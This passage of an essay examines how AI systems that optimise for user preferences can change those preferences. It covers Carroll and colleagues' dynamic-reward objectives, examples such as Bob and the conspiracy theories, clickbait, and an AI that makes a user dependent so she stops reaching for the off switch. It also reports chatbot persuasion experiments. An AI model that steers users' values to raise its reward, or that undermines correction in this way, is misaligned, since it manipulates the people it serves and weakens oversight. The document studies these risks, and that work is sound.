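Brenda has the same two experiences in either order, but ends up against faith in one case and for it in the other. If she were an ideal reasoner, the order wouldn't affect her beliefs, since someone who updates her probabilities correctly on the same evidence reaches the same result in any order. But the convent may change what she cares about, and therefore how she responds to the course. We could restrict ideal reflection to facts and arguments, but then her reflecting self would be judging a religious life without knowing what it is like to live one.

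A better reply is to trust ideal reflection only where every reasonable route leads to the same verdict. Yudkowsky's proposal is similarly restricted, since the AI is to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Most routes would probably lead to the verdict that the man who hates his craving should be treated, but they might lead to different verdicts about Brenda. The criterion would then not settle many of the changes that people disagree about most. It would still be safer than letting the proxy pick a route, because a proxy could determine Brenda's conclusion by choosing the order of her experiences.

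### Ammann's account of legitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes occur. She avoids asking which self or idealised judge should have the final word.

Legitimacy here depends on how a preference change happens, not on whether the new values are good. Political philosophers use the word similarly when they ask whether a government came to power properly, whatever they think of its policies. Ammann provisionally proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself and the more she can slow, stop or redirect it.

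She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no particular interest in jazz, but a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos about it until they become obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's does not, and Finley's is in between. Finley never set out to love jazz, and the algorithm serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced them.

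This criterion adds to the others because it applies throughout the change. Brenda may not have wanted to convert when she saw the sculpture, but her conversion can still be legitimate if she can question what she is told, keep her old friends and leave the church. Heroin weakens a user's ability to change course, so treatment can increase his control over his future preferences even if it works directly on his brain. The runner may have a great deal of control over how she rebuilds her life, even though she had none over her accident.

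Ammann also identifies preventing legitimate change as a wrong that a rule against manipulation would miss. If the lonely man had begun to want more friends, and the companion kept steering him back to his old preferences, he would have a complaint even though his preferences ended up where they started. A proxy therefore can't avoid wronging people just by keeping their values as they are.

However, being able to stop protects people less than it seems to if the change removes their wish to stop. Aneri could leave the police at any time, but every year she would be less likely to want to. The lonely man can delete the companion whenever he likes, but he too may stop wanting to. We would have to ask whether they could still take their earlier reasons seriously, as well as whether anyone would prevent them from leaving.

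Some acceptable changes also can't be stopped. Once someone has adopted a child, she can't responsibly reverse the decision because she dislikes what parenthood is doing to her values. Ammann could reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that an informed and voluntary decision to begin can make up for being unable to turn back. The less a proxy lets someone turn back, the more it should do to ensure she chose freely at the start. The government's campaign of subliminal messages gives people neither a free choice at the start nor a way to turn back.

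### Relying on preferences one has produced

Suppose the government's campaign has already succeeded and the new parent loves her child. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposes that satisfying a preference contributes to a good life only if the preference has no covert explanation. Applied strictly, this would prevent the government from excusing the campaign on the grounds that it benefits her, because satisfying preferences it had covertly produced would not benefit her. But if her love for her child still counted as such a preference, the proposal would wrongly imply that a court deciding whether to separate them had no reason, for her sake, to consider that love.

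Colburn's view may not require it. The messages explain why she first wanted to adopt, but by now she knows the child and can say what she loves about him. Her love would survive learning about the campaign, so its explanation is no longer covert. Terlazzo's argument leads to a similar conclusion, because what would have been better for her earlier self may no longer be better for the person she has become. The government also could not make amends by restoring her old preferences without her agreement, because that would impose a second change on her.

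When a proxy decides how to treat someone now, it may, and often must, take account of preferences it should never have produced. But it may not use those preferences to justify having produced them, or count them in advance as a benefit of producing them. In Happy Parent, the later rating of 128 is a strong reason to keep the family together, but it could not justify the campaign.

The proxy is also a poor judge of whether a person now has reasons for a preference that don't depend on what caused it, especially if the proxy profits from the answer. The parent's child gives her reasons that don't depend on the government, whereas the lonely man may prefer the companion only because of the techniques it still uses on him every evening. Its makers should tell him about those techniques and stop using them before they treat his wish to continue as settled. If he still wants its company after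 that, other people should take his wish seriously, but the makers can't use it to justify winning over the next user in the same way.

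## What an AI system should optimise when it can change the user's preferences

Developers who want an AI system to act for a person must state its goal precisely enough for a computer to pursue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that giving machines fixed goals is dangerous because nobody can specify them completely. He proposes three principles instead. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should be uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

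In the basic version of Russell's model, a person knows her own preferences, and the machine starts out uncertain about them and gradually learns them from what she does. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction, because her reaching for the off switch is evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want.

But a machine that can change what she wants can also change this evidence. If it makes her dependent on it, she will stop reaching for the switch, and her behaviour will correctly indicate that she wants it left on. Russell calls this difficulty "the plasticity of human preferences" and divides it into two problems. The philosophical one is how to decide for someone whose preferences change over time, for which he cites Pettigrew. The practical one is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. He argues that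 software which selects social media posts to maximise clicks will learn to make its users more predictable.

The practical problem is worse when a company profits from the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours AI that learns what each user wants, but warns that such systems could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this preference laundering, because the system's objectives become the user's wishes.

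We can't remove the wrong incentives without deciding which preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) expresses both problems in one mathematical framework and uses it to compare eight possible goals.

### A decision process with changing evaluations

Engineers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of $H$ steps.

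In the dynamic-reward version, actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates a step. The probability of what comes next depends on both of these and on the system's action $a_t$:

$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$

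Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores every possible step, including steps the person would live through in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks now about being happily manipulated next year. We write $R_\theta(t)$ for the score $R_\theta$ gives step $t$, and $\sum_t$ for a sum over all $H$ steps. The score depends on the action and on the state of the world before and after it.

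A policy is optimal relative to one cognitive state if it gets the highest total when that state's reward function scores every step:

$\pi^*_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\right]$

Carroll and colleagues regard a policy as the natural choice if it is optimal relative to every cognitive state the person could reach. If no such policy exists, they call the problem normatively ambiguous, as in Happy Parent. In Unhappy Parent every self ranks parenthood first, so the problem is unambiguous, although several of the arguments we have considered favour staying child-free.

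We have to decide whether the person's evaluations at the time of each step, or at some other time, should determine that step's score. We would still have to decide this if we treated her cognitive state as one more fact about the world and used a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we have decided how to score whole courses of events, we can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, but the rewriting doesn't help us decide how to score them.

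They define a reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how the person currently evaluates things, which is broader than our definition of a preference. Tiredness, hunger or a false belief can therefore change her reward function even though she ultimately wants the same things as before.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

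| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original evaluation | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's evaluation once influenced | 100 | −100 |

Bob initially wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has somehow become a conspiracy theorist, but once he has been influenced, he always wants to see it. No policy is optimal under both his initial and his later preferences, so it is ambiguous which one the system should follow.

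One possible goal, the real-time objective, scores each step by the evaluations the person has at that step:

$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$

An AI system could evaluate each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment, on the view that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to doing this, since the user makes each click with the preferences she has at the time.

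Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook. The first exposure scores −100, but he is a conspiracy theorist from the second step on, so each later exposure scores 100. Over $H$ steps, always showing him the material scores −100 + 100($H$ − 1), and never showing it scores 10$H$.

| Horizon | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
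| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or more, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his objection counts only once and his later enthusiasm counts at every remaining step.

A defender of the objective could say that if Bob minded so much, he should have given the first exposure a much lower score. With ten steps, a score below −800 would protect him. But if the influenced Bob then raised his own score from 100 to 200, the original Bob would need a score below −1,700. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end, and that the scores would stop measuring how much either Bob cares.

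The real-time objective resembles the diagonal approach applied moment by moment, which caused trouble in Aneri's choice of career. Bykvist's rule doesn't directly cover a life in which Bob's outlook changes after the first step. The objective also has the same problem as in the case of Chinara's novel, because it assigns no value to work that she values only as part of a life in which she finishes a book.

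### Serving the preferences the person started with

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the evaluations the person had at the start:

$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)\right]$

If later evaluations don't count, the system seems to gain nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues think developers could end up with an objective like this if they learned a user's preferences once and then trained a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations.

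The objective protects Bob if he starts uninfluenced. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −1,000. But if the developers measure his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, always showing him the material scores 1,000. This could easily happen, since a new system will meet many people whom other systems have already influenced. If Bob then happened to recover his original outlook, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again from time to time might not help, because while he remains influenced he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

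Another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, shows that even a preference nobody has tampered with can be a poor guide. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it and score every step of that life at −10. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it as long as possible. After a hundred steps, the scores he gave at each step would total about −1,000, and the total would keep falling without limit as the horizon grew.

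Bykvist could accept that Derek's ambition counts for something when we assess his life as a whole. The objective goes further, because it gives no weight to what Derek thinks of the life he actually leads. It is closer to deciding by present values alone, and Carroll and colleagues compare it to what Parfit called present-aim theory. On that theory, though, a person acts on the aims he has at the time, so Derek could give up poetry as soon as he stopped wanting it. The assistant would still be serving the aims he had at the start.

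The objective can even reward changing the preference it is meant to satisfy. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences, up from −1, but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The example is contrived, as Carroll and colleagues admit, but people often set a target knowing they will fall short of it.

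They also apply both objectives to a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. Delivering either onions or plates makes her enjoy that item more, and each dish needs three onions but only one plate. Suppose she starts out enjoying only plates. Under the real-time objective, the robot gains by blocking the plates until she gives in and delivers onions, since she will come to enjoy them and there are more of them to deliver. Under the initial-reward objective, it gains by stopping her from ever handling an onion, even when an onion would improve the team's score, in case she comes to enjoy onions. Ammann argued that preventing a legitimate change can be as objectionable as causing an illegitimate one, and this second robot prevents a legitimate change.

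### Why a short horizon is no cure

Under the real-time objective, Bob is safe if the system plans only one or two steps ahead. Short horizons prevent some kinds of influence. A system can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone if its training covers only five steps at a time, and a short horizon may end before the benefits of influence outweigh its drawbacks.

Carroll and colleagues prove that optimising the real-time objective, which scores each step by the person's evaluations at that time, can require changing those evaluations. Suppose there are finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and some action would permanently move a person from one set of evaluations to another. If the best average score per step is higher after the change than without it, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy will change her.

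The system has an incentive to change the user's preferences because it loses points for doing so only once but gains points at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then yields one extra point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. A stronger objection from the user delays this but cannot prevent it, as long as the objection is finite. The theorem also applies to a treatment that cures someone's depression, so it identifies an incentive to change people but doesn't establish whether the change would be bad.

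Short horizons also encourage some kinds of influence. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines attract users at first but leave them disillusioned with the site. Here are some made-up scores for a user who stays disillusioned once it happens:

| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| While she trusts the site | 3 | 4 |
| Once she is disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

A system that plans one step ahead shows her clickbait, because 4 is more than 3. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news scores 4 + 1 = 5, while news twice scores 3 + 3 = 6, so a longer horizon gives the system a reason to keep her trust. But news followed by clickbait scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the system still does best by misleading her at the last step, when the loss of trust falls outside its horizon.

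YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes more steps. There isn't always a simple rule for whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing scores 1 at every step. Influencing the person scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by one at each step after that. Influence has the higher total score for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction has the higher total for any shorter or longer horizon.

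Developers may not know how far ahead their system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Such a system makes one decision at a time, but if the company keeps retraining it on new sessions and its predictions become accurate, it will converge on the same policy as a system that plans the entire session. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that chatbot developers typically collect users' preferences from single interactions, which is when AI that seeks a relationship with the user is most appealing.

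### Six other objectives

Myopic reward turns the short horizon into a goal. At each step, the system maximises only

$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$

so it never sacrifices anything now to change the person's later evaluations. This protects Bob until something else influences him, after which the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It also produces clickbait, and prevents the system from carrying out useful plans that take time. It has no close counterpart among the philosophical views, because it restricts how far the system plans and takes no position on what is good for the person.

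The final-reward objective instead scores every step by the evaluations the person has at the end:

$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)\right]$

The reason to optimise for a person's final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the system can change those preferences. Under this objective, it should influence Bob even if there is only one step, because he will then rate the exposure at 100, whereas he would rate inaction at only 10 if left alone. It should keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop, because his old ambition will return and he will look back with approval on years that he hated.

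This resembles judging a decision by retrospective approval, but it uses how highly the final self rates the life he has had, as the diagonal rule does when all the weight is on the last self. Retrospective approval depends on whether he prefers that life to the alternative. In Unhappy Parent, the rating therefore favours the child-free life, by 120 to 12, while retrospective approval favours adopting.

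Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, can look like optimising final reward. Annotators read two complete responses and choose the better one, so they can end up choosing a response because it flatters them or hides information. The comparison is only approximate, because we have to treat each word as a step and imagine the annotator's evaluations changing as she reads. If we treat the whole response as one step, the same training looks myopic.

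Several of the remaining objectives use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of always doing nothing. Under their definition, a policy influences someone if it makes any sequence of evaluations she might go through more or less likely than it would be under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Accidental side effects therefore count as influence.

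Natural-shift reward scores each step by the evaluations she would have had at that time under inaction:

$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)\right]$

This objective avoids locking in a person's initial preferences because it allows for the changes she would have gone through anyway. If Fernando will come to care more about his children when he retires, the system takes that into account. But without encouragement Derek would never start writing and would stay ambitious, so the system evaluates every step by his ambitious preferences and pushes him into poetry. It would also evaluate a depressed person's treatment by the preferences she would have had if she had stayed depressed.

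Optimising natural-shift reward is close to giving priority to existing preferences. A sensible version of that priority rule also counts preferences that will exist whichever option the proxy takes, whereas natural-shift reward counts preferences that would exist if the system did not act. If the system does act, those preferences may belong to a self who never exists, and Bykvist thinks such a self's attitudes have no bearing on how good the person's life is.

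Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether. The system maximises the real-time objective, but only among policies that leave the development of her evaluations exactly as it would have been:

$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$

Forbidding the system to influence the user's preferences seems to make it harmless to score each moment by her evaluations at the time, but it rules out good influence as well as bad. A teaching assistant couldn't give a pupil a love of mathematics, and a doctor who followed the same rule couldn't cure Steven's depression. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint leaves the system with nothing to do.

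Privileged reward picks one set of evaluations, $\theta^*$, as correct and uses it throughout:

$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)\right]$

The privileged evaluations might be the ones she would have after ideal reflection, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. The objective works well if we choose the right evaluations, but it doesn't specify how to choose them. Even if we choose correctly, satisfying them may involve shifting her actual evaluations away from them, as happened to Charlie.

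The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable $\theta$.

The system may consider a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks the policy is at least as good as inaction. Among these policies, it must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that none of the others is rated higher by at least one version and no lower by the rest. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all think staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

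The table gives the policies that Carroll and colleagues found optimal in three of the examples. Where several policies tied, they listed the one that seemed least desirable.

| Objective | Bob, initially uninfluenced | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence, from three steps | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
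| Myopic | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait while the user trusts the site |
| Final | Influence | Push into poetry until the last step | News |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Privileged (initial evaluations chosen) | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

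Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do best in these examples, but most of these examples favour systems that hold back. Neither objective would let a system help someone who objects to the help at first but would later rightly welcome it.

### When every version of the person agrees

Carroll and colleagues present ParetoUD as a generalisation of the test that a nudge should have the person's approval both before and after it. But that test consults only selves who exist if the nudge goes ahead, while ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who never exist. The more ways a system can change someone, the more possible selves have a veto. If a powerful system could turn someone into a person who hated exercise, that possible person could block a harmless reminder to go for a walk. So ParetoUD may allow the most capable systems to do the least, even if nobody would ever use them to make the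 changes that gave rise to the vetoes.

ParetoUD isn't always cautious. If we treat staying child-free as inaction in Unhappy Parent, adopting is unambiguously desirable and the only Pareto efficient choice. ParetoUD would then require the system to steer the person towards a life she will rate at 12, when she could have had one she would rate at 120. Carroll and colleagues write that the objective guarantees "no harm to any 'self' by construction". That is true if harm means getting an outcome that a self ranks below inaction, but the guarantee doesn't protect the person from ending up much less satisfied with her life.

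The real-time objective goes wrong in the opposite way, at least in their view. They describe someone with these evaluations:

| | Doing nothing | Influencing her |
|---|---|---|
| Her original evaluation | 5 | 0 |
| Her evaluation once influenced | 25 | 20 |

She prefers inaction by 5 points whichever state she is in. Over three steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 under the real-time objective. Influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because it moves her into a state where she scores everything higher. Carroll and colleagues count this against the objective, since it overrides a preference she holds throughout.

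Bykvist could reply that if the higher scores mean she really does like her life more once influenced, the influenced life may be better for her. This case has the same structure as the ones he used to show that a shared ranking doesn't settle which life is better. But learned reward functions don't automatically share a scale. The influenced person might just use bigger numbers, and then the system would gain by putting people into whatever state makes them give the highest ratings. Even if the scores are comparable, she objects to the influence both before and after it, which is a strong reason for a proxy not to interfere. Whether the change would be good for her is a separate question from whether the system may bring it about, so we can't settle both with a single total.

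### Two problems with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues tested the eight objectives on small invented examples and concluded that all of them either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. The examples show that each objective fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail in practice or that every other objective would fail too. Pettigrew's weighted average, for instance, is not among the eight. Over ten steps, the original Bob would rate the life of a conspiracy theorist at −1,000 and the influenced Bob would rate it at 1,000, while the life without influence gets 100. The average therefore favours influence only if the influenced Bob has more than 55 per cent of the weight. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is a real advance, but worry that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

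They also have an argument that covers objectives not on the list. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or do nothing and leave her tired. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's problem has the same numbers and the same mathematical structure. If you think the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective that depends only on this structure can give both verdicts.

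The argument is sound, but it may show only that the model leaves out too much. Bob and Diana differ in ways that matter under the theories of acceptable preference change. The nudge might work by reminding Diana of reasons she already accepts, and she may have asked for a trainer because she knows what she is like when tired. Bob has probably acquired false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could judge outcomes by what a person would want if their beliefs were correct, which would protect Bob without any general theory of changing preferences. It wouldn't help with Derek, who may not have made any mistake.

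They accept that the model could include such details, but doubt that developers could identify all the relevant ones and elicit them from users. They also note that their reward functions score the system's actions and have no explicit way to score a change from one set of evaluations to another, so meta-preferences enter only indirectly. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks for a burger. Her first request was about how the assistant should treat her later preferences, and a model that records only how much she wants a burger at each time would leave this out. Including her meta-preferences would distinguish many cases that now look the same, though they could change too.

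### Known preferences and a neutral default

The framework assumes that the designers know every evaluation the person could come to have and how each action would affect her. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are right about the philosophical problem, as Happy Parent showed.

But some objectives depend on this knowledge far more than others. Initial reward requires one measurement of the person as she is now, whereas ParetoUD requires knowing how she would evaluate things in cognitive states she may never reach. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from people already in those states (conspiracy theorists, in Bob's case), assuming that people in the same state evaluate things alike.

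Asking about people's preferences can also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the two descriptions give the same information. A system that asks someone what she wants may already be influencing her, so there may be no initial evaluation free of its influence for it to serve.

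The other assumption is that doing nothing is a meaningful option. This is plausible for Diana's trainer, which can stay silent. But a recommendation system has to show something, and whatever it shows will affect its users. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site that ranked posts by votes would probably show it, though they acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, constrained real-time reward would require the system to leave users as disillusioned as clickbait would have made them.

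Even when a system can stay silent, its silence may not be neutral. The lonely man who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year would feel its sudden absence. If a rival company's software would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist anyway, the inaction baseline includes that change, so natural-shift reward would score the system by the preferences the rival had given him. We can use the baseline to measure what difference a system makes, but we need a further argument to treat what would have happened without the system as the standard of good treatment.

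The problem grows when a system serves many people at once. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent the combined preferences of a group, and *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that an AI system could shift these by changing the preferences of enough members. If 55 of a hundred users oppose a policy and 45 support it, a system that follows the majority needs to change only six users' minds to reverse its instructions, even though the other 94 users' preferences stay the same.

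Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should regulate how AI systems affect the development of preferences over time, instead of looking for a fixed set of preferences to satisfy. They want that development to be coherent, grounded in accurate information, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and to leave her more able to act. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values, which would let a system treat Alice's craving for a burger differently from her commitment to her health. Their proposal comes closer to judging how a change happens than any of the eight objectives do. The distinction helps less with Derek, because his ambition and later misery both concern what kind of life he should lead. A system that required his endorsement on reflection would still need to know whether to ask him before or after he became a poet.

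## Measured effects of AI systems on preferences, and limits on influence

In Bob's case, we assumed that showing him conspiracy theories would change his preferences. We need experiments to find out whether AI systems change what real people value, and how long any change lasts. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on duration.

### Two weeks or a few minutes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot running on Doubao, ByteDance's language model. In four conversations, the chatbot had instructions to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it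 was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. The other four were controls and covered neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
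| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d compares a change with the ordinary spread of scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Cohen's d was 1.58 right after the arguments for severity and more than 2 at the follow-up. For the arguments for leniency, it was between 0.83 and 1.05. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the last two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect hadn't faded.

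Chance could produce a similar pattern. Someone who gives an act an unusually high rating one day will tend to give it a more ordinary one next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot nearly always argued for a rating closer to the middle, so this drift would look like persuasion. The flat control average doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They chose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random only when the rating was exactly 5, and it would have been better to do so for every act.

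The control also can't separate the effect of an AI from the effect of hearing anyone argue for five minutes. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, since an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days, but their experiment had no human persuader for comparison. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them without finding that person especially convincing.

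Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a much briefer effect in a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant advised three strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the city they live in now. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire that compared how much weight they gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

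Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before giving their advice, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each), while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help the person reason without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. Even so, all three chatbot groups moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers on a six-point scale (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51).

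Participants then spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without any AI, and the difference between the chatbot groups and the readers almost vanished. The chatbot groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers, who had been drifting slowly towards personal values, rose by another 0.11. Most of the original shift came from participants giving more weight to achievement and power, and they did not report a comparable loss of concern for other people.

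### Why the results differ

The chatbot in Hong Kong was meant to persuade, while the ones in the American study were instructed not to, which probably explains some of the contrast. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to strengthen particular values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later. So deliberate attempts to change values can have lasting effects without AI.

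The studies also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people to rate the same eight acts each time. A participant who had accepted an argument about the manager could remember that conclusion two weeks later without having changed their mind about anything else. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questions about their general values each time, so participants couldn't rely on remembering an earlier answer. An opinion about one case could easily last longer than a change in someone's general priorities.

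The two results are compatible because Rahman and colleagues did not follow up with participants two weeks later, and Teng and colleagues did not test whether their participants had become stricter or more lenient about acts they hadn't discussed. To find out what makes an effect last, researchers would have to give both kinds of instruction to the same chatbot, then test people on old and new cases after the same delay.

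Rahman and colleagues think that a conversation makes some of a person's values more prominent while she forms a judgement, and that these values recede afterwards. If so, what she ultimately wants may not have changed. But a temporary shift can have lasting effects. Someone who discusses a job offer in another city with a chatbot and signs the contract that evening may have moved by the time her usual priorities return.

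### Judgements, behaviour and lasting preferences

A participant's moral rating can change while their preferences stay the same. For example, the chatbot might have suggested that the manager's relative had talents her colleagues overlooked. A participant who believed this could rate the promotion less harshly while disapproving of favouritism as much as before.

Participants' ratings of deserved punishment suggest that the change was narrow. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the ratings did not change significantly. When it argued for severity, they rose, but only at the follow-up. If participants had adopted a generally stricter or more lenient morality, we might expect their punishment ratings to have shifted more consistently. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that judgements about punishment are a separate response that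 builds on earlier moral evaluation.

Rahman and colleagues also collected the advice that people wrote, which is closer to behaviour. Each person's advice resembled what their own chatbot had written more than what the same model had written to another participant about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured the personal or the social option, so we know that people reused their chatbot's words and ideas, but not whether this changed what they recommended. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and people may be harder or easier to influence when the dilemma is their own.

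Social media research provides better evidence about behaviour. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This shows that using the platform affected them, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of everything else on the site. A study of lasting preferences would need to measure people's values before months of ordinary use and again well afterwards, and compare them with those of similar people who did not use the system.

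### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments use short conversations designed by researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analyses 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

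Claude itself classified the conversations. It first checked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it then checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
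|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

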